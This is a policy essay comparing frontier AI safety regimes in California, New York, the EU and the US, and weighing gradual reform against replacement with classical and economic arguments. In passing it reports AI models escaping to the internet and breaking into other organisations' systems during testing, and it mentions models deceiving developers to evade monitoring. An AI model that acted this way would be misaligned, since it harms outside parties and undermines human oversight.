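# Moving from present AI safety practices to stronger regimes: path dependence and the feasibility of reform

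## Present AI safety arrangements and what a stronger regime would add

AI safety policy consists of the measures developers and governments use to try to keep highly capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm. A person might misuse a system, for example to design a biological weapon, or a system might act in ways its developer did not intend. Most of the policy adopted so far applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which only a few companies can afford to train. This policy is very recent. California's law, the first in any US state specifically for frontier models, took effect in January 2026, and the European Union gained the power to fine developers of these models only in August of that year.

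A safety practice is something a developer does to find or reduce risk, such as testing a model before release, whether or not any rule requires it. A regime is a set of rules and the bodies that apply, check and enforce them. Frontier AI has many safety practices but much less of a regime, and the regime that exists relies heavily on documents the companies write themselves.

### Company frameworks

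The central document of this kind is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' risk governance with the EU's code for advanced models. It listed a framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

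The frameworks differ in detail, but all make conditional promises. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, the company will apply certain safeguards before going further. The company chooses the tests and the threshold, judges its own results, and can rewrite the framework. By the time of the Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind had reached version 3.0 of its framework and Anthropic version 2.2. Revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but a purely voluntary framework gives no assurance that the next version will be as strict.

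### State laws in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) observes that the law codifies practices a few developers already followed voluntarily. The law also extends these practices to companies that did not follow them.

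SB 53 covers frontier developers, which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The duties concern catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

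A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it guards against theft of its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model, and a large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

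Other information goes to the state but not to the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

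California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. The explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that a company violates the law if it breaks its own published framework. Most of the law's force comes from this provision, since before 2026 a company that ignored its framework risked only some embarrassment. But the company still writes the framework, and it can weaken the text as long as it publishes the change and its justification within 30 days. The fine is also small for the firms concerned, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company the law counts as large.

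SB 53 omits several safeguards that SB 1047 would have required, including yearly audits by independent assessors, the ability to shut a model down completely, and safety protocols in place before training. Congress could also preempt state AI laws, which would override SB 53 along with the others. Even without preemption, California can accept compliance with certain federal rules in place of its own.

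New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring it into line with California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk.

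The two laws differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written in January 2026 before the last amendment, puts New York's deadline for incident reports at 72 hours and its penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The institutional differences may matter more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, with authority to make rules. California's legislators considered giving their attorney general similar power over the law's key definitions but removed the provision. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which need the legislature's approval to take effect.

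### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

Of these arrangements, only the EU's AI Act lets a public authority demand access to a frontier model and order its developer to make changes to it. The Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must notify the European Commission that they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate its risks.

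The Act states those duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out the detail. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while one that does not sign has to show it some other way, but the legal duties are the same for both. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

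The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts from the company framework and specifies what it must contain. A signatory must sort each systemic risk into tiers, state which tiers it considers acceptable and why, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. Before putting a model on the market, it identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The framework must be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. These requirements are considerably stricter than SB 53's, but the provider still writes the criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the Commission's AI Office.

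The experts who chaired the drafting of this chapter published a list of concerns alongside it. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They also endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies about compliance. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require risk mitigation, and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion would face a maximum of €1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million. The postponements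 in 2026 concern a different part of the Act. The rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, moved to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products moved to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Enforcement is at an early stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems during testing in the summer. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,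 2026), the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The case may test the Act's scope, because the Act exempts research and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. Instead, it has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU Code but not the accord.

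Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways.
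2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The design resembles the way listed companies handle their accounts. But a financial auditor checks a company's books against public accounting standards, and no comparable standard exists for the safety of a frontier model. For now, an auditor under the Accord will therefore check whether a company's own controls work as the company intends. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

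The original text had no dates, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

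The Accord carries no penalties and creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. According to the Accord's text, however, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

An earlier federal measure is harder to assess. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the review of frontier models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). In a coalition letter that September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still asking the White House to publish its framework for these reviews so that Congress could draw on it.

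### A ladder of strength

These arrangements differ in what companies are asked to do and in what happens if they do not comply. Ranking the arrangements on six levels makes them easier to compare.

1. **Publish a framework.** The developer states what it tests for and how it would respond. The company frameworks of 2025 are the plain case.
2. **Be legally bound to follow it.** The developer still writes the promise, but a public authority can punish a breach. SB 53 does this.
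3. **Outside audit.** Someone other than the developer checks the developer's work. SB 1047 would have required this every year.
4. **Standards set by the state.** A public body decides what counts as adequate testing or acceptable risk. New York's new office could use its rulemaking authority to move in this direction.
5. **Power to block a release.** A public authority can keep a model off the market or take it off. The AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled is an example.
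6. **Limits on development itself.** The state restricts what a company may train or run on its own premises, whether or not it plans to release anything. SB 1047 came near this with its conditions on starting to train a model. A cap on computing power or a mandatory pause would be a purer case.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Rungs reached | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
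| Company frameworks | In use | 1 | None, unless a law adds one |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 1 and 2 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 1 and 2, with an opening to 4 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 2, parts of 3 and 4, and 5 after release | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model |
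| White House Accord | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | 3, by promise only | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. The EU partly reaches the third rung because the AI Office can commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. The Office chooses when to use this power, so it is weaker than a requirement for regular audits. The EU partly reaches the fourth rung because the Code prescribes the steps of a risk assessment but lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. On the fifth rung, the EU's powers apply mainly once a model is on the market, and a provider does not need the Commission's permission to launch.

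The Accord calls for outside audits, which neither American state requires, but unlike the two states' laws, it is not legally binding. An arrangement can therefore include a stronger safeguard while lacking a more basic one. The Accord's audits may be worth less because companies choose their own auditors and can leave the scheme at will.

Nothing now in force reaches the sixth rung. The Code comes closest, since signatories promise to base decisions about development, as well as release and use, on whether the risks are acceptable, but they judge that themselves. The gap matters in practice because the models involved in the summer's break-ins did their damage during testing, before a power that begins at release would have applied.

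### The question of the next rung

Reform here means a deliberate change to a regime's rules or to the bodies that enforce them. Path dependence means that earlier choices affect how difficult later ones are, or whether they are available at all. Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which an arrangement persists even though a better one is known.

The arrangements described above largely grew out of one another. Companies wrote frameworks, California required the largest companies to publish and follow theirs, New York's governor had her state's law redrafted to match California's, and the EU Code opens with a commitment to adopt a similar framework. Each step may have been possible only because of the one before, or legislators may equally have had other options and chosen the one closest to existing practice. The sequence alone is not enough to tell which. The answer matters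 a good deal to anyone who wants mandatory audits, a release licence or a limit on training, because it bears on whether those measures must build on the present arrangements.

People disagree about whether and how to move from present AI safety practices to a stronger regime. Gradualists, following Aristotle's view of constitutions, say reformers should build the next stage from arrangements that developers and governments already accept. Advocates of replacement say those arrangements are part of the problem and a strong regime has to displace them. Others say reformers should draft strong rules now and pass them when a crisis makes them politically possible. Defenders of light rules say governments should stay close to present arrangements until they have better evidence of what stronger ones would achieve.

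## The case for starting from arrangements people already accept

Gradualists take their main idea from Aristotle's *Politics*. In a passage on what a statesman ought to know, Aristotle held that any change of government should be one that people, "starting from their existing constitutions, will be both willing and able to adopt". By a constitution he meant the way a state organises its offices, who holds the highest power, and what the state is for, which is fairly close to a regime in the modern sense.

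### Aristotle on reform

The remark comes in Book IV, where Aristotle criticizes other political writers. Some of them study only the best possible constitution, which few states have the means to adopt. Others look for something more attainable but dismiss the constitution they live under and praise a single model, such as Sparta's. Aristotle compares the statesman to a gymnastic trainer, who should know the ideal regimen but also be able to help a client who does not want to reach peak condition. A statesman likewise needs to know how to keep a mediocre constitution going and repair its faults.

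He thinks reforming an old constitution is as much trouble as founding a new one, because unlearning is as hard as learning. A reformer who starts from existing arrangements therefore has to allow for the effort of giving up old habits. Being willing to accept a reform is also a separate condition from being able to carry it out. An AI developer might be willing to undergo a safety audit but unable to because nobody has yet worked out the standards, or it might be able to pause training but refuse.

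In Book II of the Politics, Aristotle asks whether a state should replace a law when a better one is available, and he starts with the case for doing so. He argues that medicine improved because doctors departed from tradition, and that politics may be an art like medicine. Many old customs were barbarous. The early Greeks bought their brides, and at Cumae a man accused of murder was guilty if enough of the accuser's relatives testified against him. People generally want what is good, "and not merely what their fathers had". Written laws are also general, while actions are particular, so no legislator can foresee everything.

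He then argues for caution because law, unlike medicine, depends on habit. He says people obey a law only out of habit, and habits take time to form. A state that changes its laws readily weakens the force of law, so when the gain is small it is better to live with the mistake. He ends by asking whether every law should be open to change and who should be allowed to change it, but leaves both questions for another occasion.

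This argument fits poorly with the modern idea of reform in many small steps. If every change weakens the habit of obedience, a reformer should make only a few substantial changes. The effect is probably smaller for a handful of AI companies with legal departments than for the citizens of a Greek city. Still, a safety law that legislators amend every year may never become routine for the engineers who have to follow it.

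Aristotle had another reason to worry about small changes. In Book V, on how constitutions fall, he compares minor breaches of the law to minor expenses, which can ruin a household because nobody notices any one of them. Ambracia had a low property qualification for office and eventually had none. At Thurii, the law let a man serve as general only at intervals of four years, and some popular young officers set out to repeal it. The magistrates in charge objected at first, then gave way because they believed the rest of the constitution would stand. They were then unable to stop the officers from changing other laws, and the officers ended up ruling the city.

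He also saw that a rule's effect can change without anyone amending it. If a city fixes a property qualification in money and money becomes plentiful, more people qualify, and the constitution shifts towards democracy. He proposed comparing the city's total assessed wealth with the earlier figure, every year in some states and every three or five years in larger ones, and adjusting the qualification in proportion. The EU's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations has the same weakness, since it will cover more models as training runs grow.

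### From Solon to "muddling through"

Plutarch's *Life of Solon* describes a reformer who worked within the limits of what people would accept. When someone later asked Solon whether he had given the Athenians the best laws, he replied, "The best they would receive." Early in the sixth century BC, Athens was close to civil war. Poor farmers had pledged themselves as security for loans, and creditors were selling some of them abroad as slaves. The poor wanted their debts cancelled and the land redistributed. Both sides accepted Solon as lawgiver, the rich because he was well off and the poor because he was honest. He cancelled the debts and banned loans secured on a person, but he did not redistribute land. He kept the magistracies for the wealthier classes and gave the poorest citizens a place in the assembly and on juries.

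An acceptable reform can still be a large one, as when Solon cancelled every debt in Athens. He made changes that people would either agree to or submit to under compulsion, and at first he pleased neither side. The Athenians came round only after they had seen the benefits. Solon then obtained leave to travel for ten years, hoping that people would get used to his laws while nobody could press him to change them. Plutarch contrasts him with Lycurgus of Sparta, who made his citizens economically equal, largely by force. What people "would receive" depended partly on who proposed it, since Lycurgus had been a king and had powerful friends, while Solon had only the confidence of the citizens.

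Solon's concession of the right to sit on juries seemed trivial at first, but most disputes ended up in court, which made the jurors, in a sense, masters of the laws. His political settlement broke down. The old factions revived while he was abroad, and after his return the assembly voted one of their leaders, Peisistratus, a bodyguard of fifty men with clubs. Nobody kept count of how many he actually had, and he used them to seize the acropolis and make himself tyrant. Yet Peisistratus kept most of Solon's laws. Ordinary rules that people had grown used to survived the collapse of the political order, which is some support for Aristotle's view of habit.

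Machiavelli advises reformers to keep at least the look of the old ways, even if the new rules are completely different (*Discourses on Livy*, in the chapter *That he who would reform the institutions of a free state*). When the Romans replaced their king with two consuls, they gave the consuls no more than the twelve attendants the king had had. They also appointed a priest with the title of king to perform a yearly sacrifice that only a king could perform. This approach depends on people not looking closely, so it would probably work less well on an AI company, whose lawyers would notice new obligations in a familiar-looking framework.

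Machiavelli argues in *The Prince* that everyone who did well under the old order becomes an enemy of the new one, while those who might benefit support it only half-heartedly. He says these supporters fear opponents who have the law on their side and do not really believe in something they have not yet experienced. Starting from familiar arrangements eases both problems, since fewer people stand to lose and supporters have some experience to go on.

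Machiavelli, however, concluded that reformers who depend on persuasion fail and that those who can use force usually succeed, because people are easy to persuade but hard to keep persuaded. His example was Savonarola, the friar who was ruined in Florence once the crowd stopped believing in him. For a modern regulator, force means inspections, fines and court orders. Gradualists can accept Machiavelli's diagnosis, but his remedy is closer to building up enforcement early.

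In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke argued that a state without "the means of some change" cannot preserve itself, but that reformers should alter only the part that has failed and use the sound parts to repair it. His model was the Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William of Orange and James's daughter Mary. The Lords and Commons carried on as before, the crown stayed in the family, and Lord Somers drafted the Declaration of Right to hide the break in the succession.

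Burke's rule is useful only if people agree on which part has failed. If the problem with California's law is that a $1 million fine is too small, legislators can raise the fine and leave the rest alone. But if the problem is that companies judge their own safety, most of the present arrangements share it, and reformers have fewer sound parts to build on.

Karl Popper did not share Burke's reverence for inherited institutions, but he arrived at a similar policy through the philosophy of science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted citizens to treat institutions as human designs and examine them as critically as scientists examine theories. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted "piecemeal social engineering" with the utopian kind, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. Rebuilding a society disrupts many people's lives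 for a long time, so the planners learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have shown the plan was failing. With a smaller reform, a government can see what went wrong and fix it.

*Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering* (Afisi, 2020) describes Popper's attitude as bold in theory and cautious in action. According to Baruch, in *Popper on Utilizing Knowledge*, Popper's political books allow a government to act on a scientific theory only if it can go back to the earlier policy should the theory prove false.

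In 1959 the American political scientist Charles Lindblom defended the way officials make policy in practice, which he called "muddling through". They compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and then compare again. The textbook method was to set out all the objectives, compare every option and choose the best. Lindblom argued that this could work for controlling traffic on a bridge, but that in a major question of foreign policy any model would capture only a trivial share of what mattered.

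Lindblom also pointed out that people can agree on a next step without agreeing on where they want to end up. American liberals and conservatives both supported extending old-age insurance, for different reasons. Similarly, a company that wants its competitors to bear the same costs and a campaigner who fears human extinction could both support incident reporting.

### Four premises

Taken together, these writers supply an argument with four premises:

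1. A regime works only if the people who must run it and obey it are willing to do so.
2. Habits and skills from existing arrangements carry over to new ones that resemble them.
3. Small steps let reformers see their mistakes.
4. Reformers can undo the mistakes they find.

If all this is true, reformers should begin with what people already accept and proceed by stages. The points about willingness and habit come from Aristotle, and the claims about mistakes come mainly from Popper and Lindblom. A reader can accept either half of the argument without the other.

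Developers' willingness matters in AI safety because regulators depend on them for information. California's Office of Emergency Services will learn of many incidents only if the developer reports them, and a hostile developer can report as little as the law allows. But the premise that reform requires developers' consent is too strong. Solon used compulsion, Machiavelli recommended it, and companies routinely obey laws they lobbied against. A regime needs willing legislators and officials, but it needs only enough cooperation from developers to keep enforcement manageable.

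The premise about habits and skills is most convincing for reforms close to current practice. A company that already tests its models for biological risk has staff and procedures it can show to an outside auditor, but it has no comparable experience of stopping a training run because an official told it to. Aristotle considered even unanimously approved laws useless if nobody had educated the citizens to live by them.

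Bad habits carry over as well. If developers get used to deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable, a law that builds on this habit gives them more to unlearn later. Aristotle's remark about unlearning is then a reason not to start from some accepted arrangements. Gradualists can reply that a reformer may keep the testing and stop letting developers judge their own risk, much as Solon kept Draco's homicide laws and repealed the rest. This is a good reply, but it means that reformers cannot choose what to build on by acceptance alone.

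Small steps reveal mistakes when the consequences appear quickly, often, and in a form that people can trace to the rule, but rare disasters don't meet these conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weak safety rule leaves a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a strong rule leaves 0.1 percent. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is about 86 percent under the weak rule and 99.7 percent under the strong one. With these or similar numbers, legislators could learn very little from three quiet years about which kind of rule they had. Near misses happen more often than disasters and people can learn more from them, which is a good reason to make incident reporting one of the early steps.

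In another chapter of the *Discourses*, *How a free government existing in a corrupt city may be preserved*, Machiavelli considers whether to reform decayed institutions gradually or all at once and calls both courses "all but impossible". Gradual reform requires someone who notices the trouble while it is still distant and can convince people who can only guess at it. He thought that by the time everyone can see the defect, ordinary means are no longer enough.

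The premise that reformers can undo their mistakes assumes they can reverse both the rule and the harm. Popper was mostly concerned with damage done by the reform itself, and a government can usually abandon a badly designed scheme. In AI safety, much of the damage would come from what a weak rule failed to prevent. Legislators can strengthen the rule afterwards, but they cannot recall a released pathogen or recover every copy of a stolen model. As the magistrates at Thurii discovered, even the rule may be harder to restore than it looks.

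The two premises about mistakes therefore hold only when AI systems become just a little more dangerous between one revision of the rules and the next. A minor amendment to a statute can be a large gamble if it leaves a fast-growing risk in place until the next amendment. When the danger grows slowly, the worst mistake is likely to be an accident that people survive and learn from, and Popper's method works. But if models that were useless to a would-be bioterrorist become a real help within a single legislative session, the first visible mistake may be irreversible.

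The premises about willingness and habit do not depend on the size of the danger in this way. A rule that people resent and do not know how to follow is likely to work badly whether the stakes are high or low. But these premises concern only whether a reform will take hold, and a popular, familiar and well-run reform can still be far too weak.

### Turning developers' practices into law

For AI, the gradualist plan is to take practices that developers already follow, make them law, and then tighten the law. The forecaster Wildeford described this route in February 2025 in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Individual companies first write their own policies, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. They then make joint commitments with governments, such as those made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Practices that prove workable become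 the industry norm. If some companies ignore the norm, or if it is too weak, governments can write it into law and add requirements that no company volunteered for.

Wildeford favors beginning with voluntary measures and cites aviation as a precedent. Airlines adopted safety standards through their own associations, and those standards later formed the basis of federal regulation. His practical reason is that legislators find it hard to write good rules for harms that nobody yet understands well. The US National Environmental Policy Act was meant to protect the environment, but its reviews have delayed clean-energy projects for years. A trial by willing companies gives legislators some evidence that a rule is workable before they impose it on everyone.

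Voluntary practices can gain some legal force without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies do. If most developers take a precaution, those that don't may therefore be held liable for omitting it.

SB 53 partly follows this route. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, Anthropic endorsed the final bill, and OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, though they stressed the need for federal preemption. Machiavelli's account of friends and enemies helps explain this mild reception, because some companies that did well under the old order have a reason to support the new one. A company that already pays for safety testing loses little when the law requires it, and gains if its rivals now have to pay as well.

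That support may not extend to stricter rules. Companies backed or tolerated SB 53 partly because it required little they were not already doing, and a company that accepts a duty to publish its own framework has not agreed to let a regulator write it. Legislators who try to tighten the law may therefore face the opposition they avoided the first time, though they would have some advantages, including a working reporting system and officials who know the subject.

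They might also have better evidence. Brookings presents the law as a way to gather information for future regulation, and incident reports could expose a weakness before it led to a disaster. That depends on what companies put in them, and Brookings considers it an open question whether the law's transparency reports will contain meaningful information or become boilerplate.

Wildeford himself doubts that there is time for the whole sequence. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems have gone from random guessing to superhuman performance on some tasks in two or three years. Companies can also break voluntary promises, as Google did when it dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and competition gives even careful companies a motive to cut corners. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and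 killed 78 people, but after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to pass laws. Wildeford concludes that governments may have to impose stronger rules earlier than they normally would, and accept the risk that some will involve bad trade-offs.

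## The case for replacing accepted arrangements

Advocates of replacement do not expect a series of acceptable steps to lead to an adequate regime. They want reformers to work out what measures the danger requires and replace existing arrangements with them, a process political scientists call displacement. Four arguments from outside AI policy support this approach, though most of the thinkers who made them were wary of wholesale reform.

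### Local peaks

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus compared possible societies to points on a landscape, where height represents justice and distance represents how much two societies differ. If the landscape has a single peak, anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach it. On a rugged landscape with many peaks, the walker stops at the top of a nearby hill, where every small step leads down even if there is a much higher mountain farther away.

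The same can happen with safety rules. As an invented example, suppose a regime scores 30 out of 100 for safety when developers only publish frameworks, and 50 once a law requires them to follow those frameworks. Legislators could then also have the state write the safety standards, send public inspectors to check the developers' work, and require a licence for each release.

| Changes made | Safety score |
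|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| State standards | 45 |
| Inspectors | 47 |
| Licence | 40 |
| State standards and inspectors | 49 |
| State standards and licence | 42 |
| Inspectors and licence | 44 |
| All three | 80 |

Each change could plausibly do harm by itself. With official standards but no inspectors, developers may drop their own tests and declare that they meet the official ones. Inspectors without standards can only confirm that a company followed its own document, and their approval may reassure legislators more than it should. A licence without either gives official approval to a company's unverified claims. A gradualist who keeps only the changes that raise the score climbs from 30 to 50 and stays there. To reach 80, legislators must make all three changes together or accept lower scores for a while.

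Landscapes are rugged when the value of one feature depends on others. Gaus drew on a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which a system has N yes-or-no features and each interacts with K others. If K is zero, a reformer can improve each feature separately, and there is only one peak. If every feature interacts with every other, the heights are random. A combination is a local peak if it is higher than all N of its neighbours, and in the random case the probability of this is 1/(N + 1). A regime with ten features has 1,024 possible forms, and on average about 93 of them would be local peaks if all the features interacted.

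Real regulations depend on one another to varying degrees. Incident reporting is probably useful whatever the other rules are, while a licence is worth little without good standards. The argument is therefore more convincing for stronger measures, such as licensing, than for weaker ones, such as incident reporting.

Gaus himself used the landscape to argue against steering by ideals. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes his view that reformers often have to choose between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal. People understand arrangements close to their own far better than remote ones, so they may be wrong about where the ideal lies. The Niskanen Center's *Political idealism leads us astray* argues more bluntly that ideals are predictions based on guesswork and that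 even a confident believer is probably wrong.

Advocates of replacement can reply that they are proposing a familiar kind of regulation, not a perfectly just society. Approval before use is far from current AI practice, but governments have licensed medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors for decades. This reply is fair with respect to legal procedures but weaker on the content of the rules, because there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model would deceive its examiners.

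The landscape metaphor can also mislead. Wiens (2017) warns that people overlook parts of a subject once they let a metaphor define it. A landscape is fixed, for instance, but AI models keep improving, so a regime can get worse without anyone changing its rules. Reform can also get harder with delay, because people invest in the rules they have.

### The theory of the second best

In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. Meeting more of the conditions can even make things worse, though many economists had assumed it was always an improvement.

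A common illustration is a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river. Suppose buyers will pay a price of 10 − Q when the factory makes Q units, and each unit costs 2 to produce and does 4 worth of damage to the river. Output is ideal when the price equals the full cost of 6, so Q = 4. The monopolist ignores the river and maximises profit, (10 − Q)Q − 2Q, which also happens to give Q = 4. If the government breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about the pollution, competition lowers the price to 2 and raises output to 8. The value to buyers, minus production costs and damage, falls from 8 to zero.

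A release licence for AI models could misfire in a similar way if no rule covered internal use. A developer facing slow approval would have a reason to keep its strongest models in-house for longer and use them for its own research, where the licence would not apply and outsiders see little. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during internal use. Whether the licence reduced overall risk would depend on how much risk it shifted from release to internal use.

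But the theory is just as much of a problem for advocates of replacement. An ideal regime for AI would presumably include an agreement between the United States and China, which neither country can bring about alone. A pause that would be wise under such an agreement might be unwise without it. Lipsey and Lancaster's result gives no general ranking of incomplete regimes, so a reformer who can put nine-tenths of the ideal in place still has to show that this would be better than what exists.

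### Regulators in form only

Some institutions look like working regulators but do not regulate. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study economic development, call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes coloured like venomous ones. Their book *Building State Capability* (2017) describes governments that adopt laws and organisation charts which foreign donors recognise. This brings them money and legitimacy, so they have little reason to make the new bodies function.

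Delhi's driver licensing system had examiners, forms and a legal requirement, but a licence was poor evidence that its holder could drive. A 2007 study by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that many applicants paid an agent and got a licence without taking the driving test.

Critics see something similar in the companies' frameworks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger rating in its framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had dismantled its Preparedness team, whose job was to assess whether models reach such thresholds. Bilge writes for the campaign group ControlAI, and OpenAI may have moved the work to other staff. Still, someone who read only the framework would not have learned that the team was gone.

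Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock blame much of the mimicry on reformers who import a complete design from elsewhere, so they would not endorse wholesale replacement. They recommend picking a specific problem, trying something small and adapting it. They also warn against giving a new organisation more work than it can handle, which might well happen to a new department that had to license the whole frontier AI industry. Their evidence supports judging a regulator by what it does, such as whether it has ever refused a licence, but this test applies equally to gradual and radical reforms.

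### Machiavelli's new ruler

Machiavelli's advice to keep the look of the old ways was meant for reformers of a free state. In the next chapter of the *Discourses* (Book I, chapter 26), he tells a new ruler who wants absolute power, and whose position is weak, to make everything new instead, with new offices, new names and new men. The ruler should enrich the poor, pull down cities and build others, and ensure that all rank and wealth come from him. Machiavelli's model is Philip of Macedon, who moved people between provinces as herdsmen move their flocks.

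Machiavelli called these methods cruel and said it was better to live as a private citizen than to rule by them. But he thought most rulers who avoided them took a very harmful middle course because they did not know how to be either wholly good or wholly bad.

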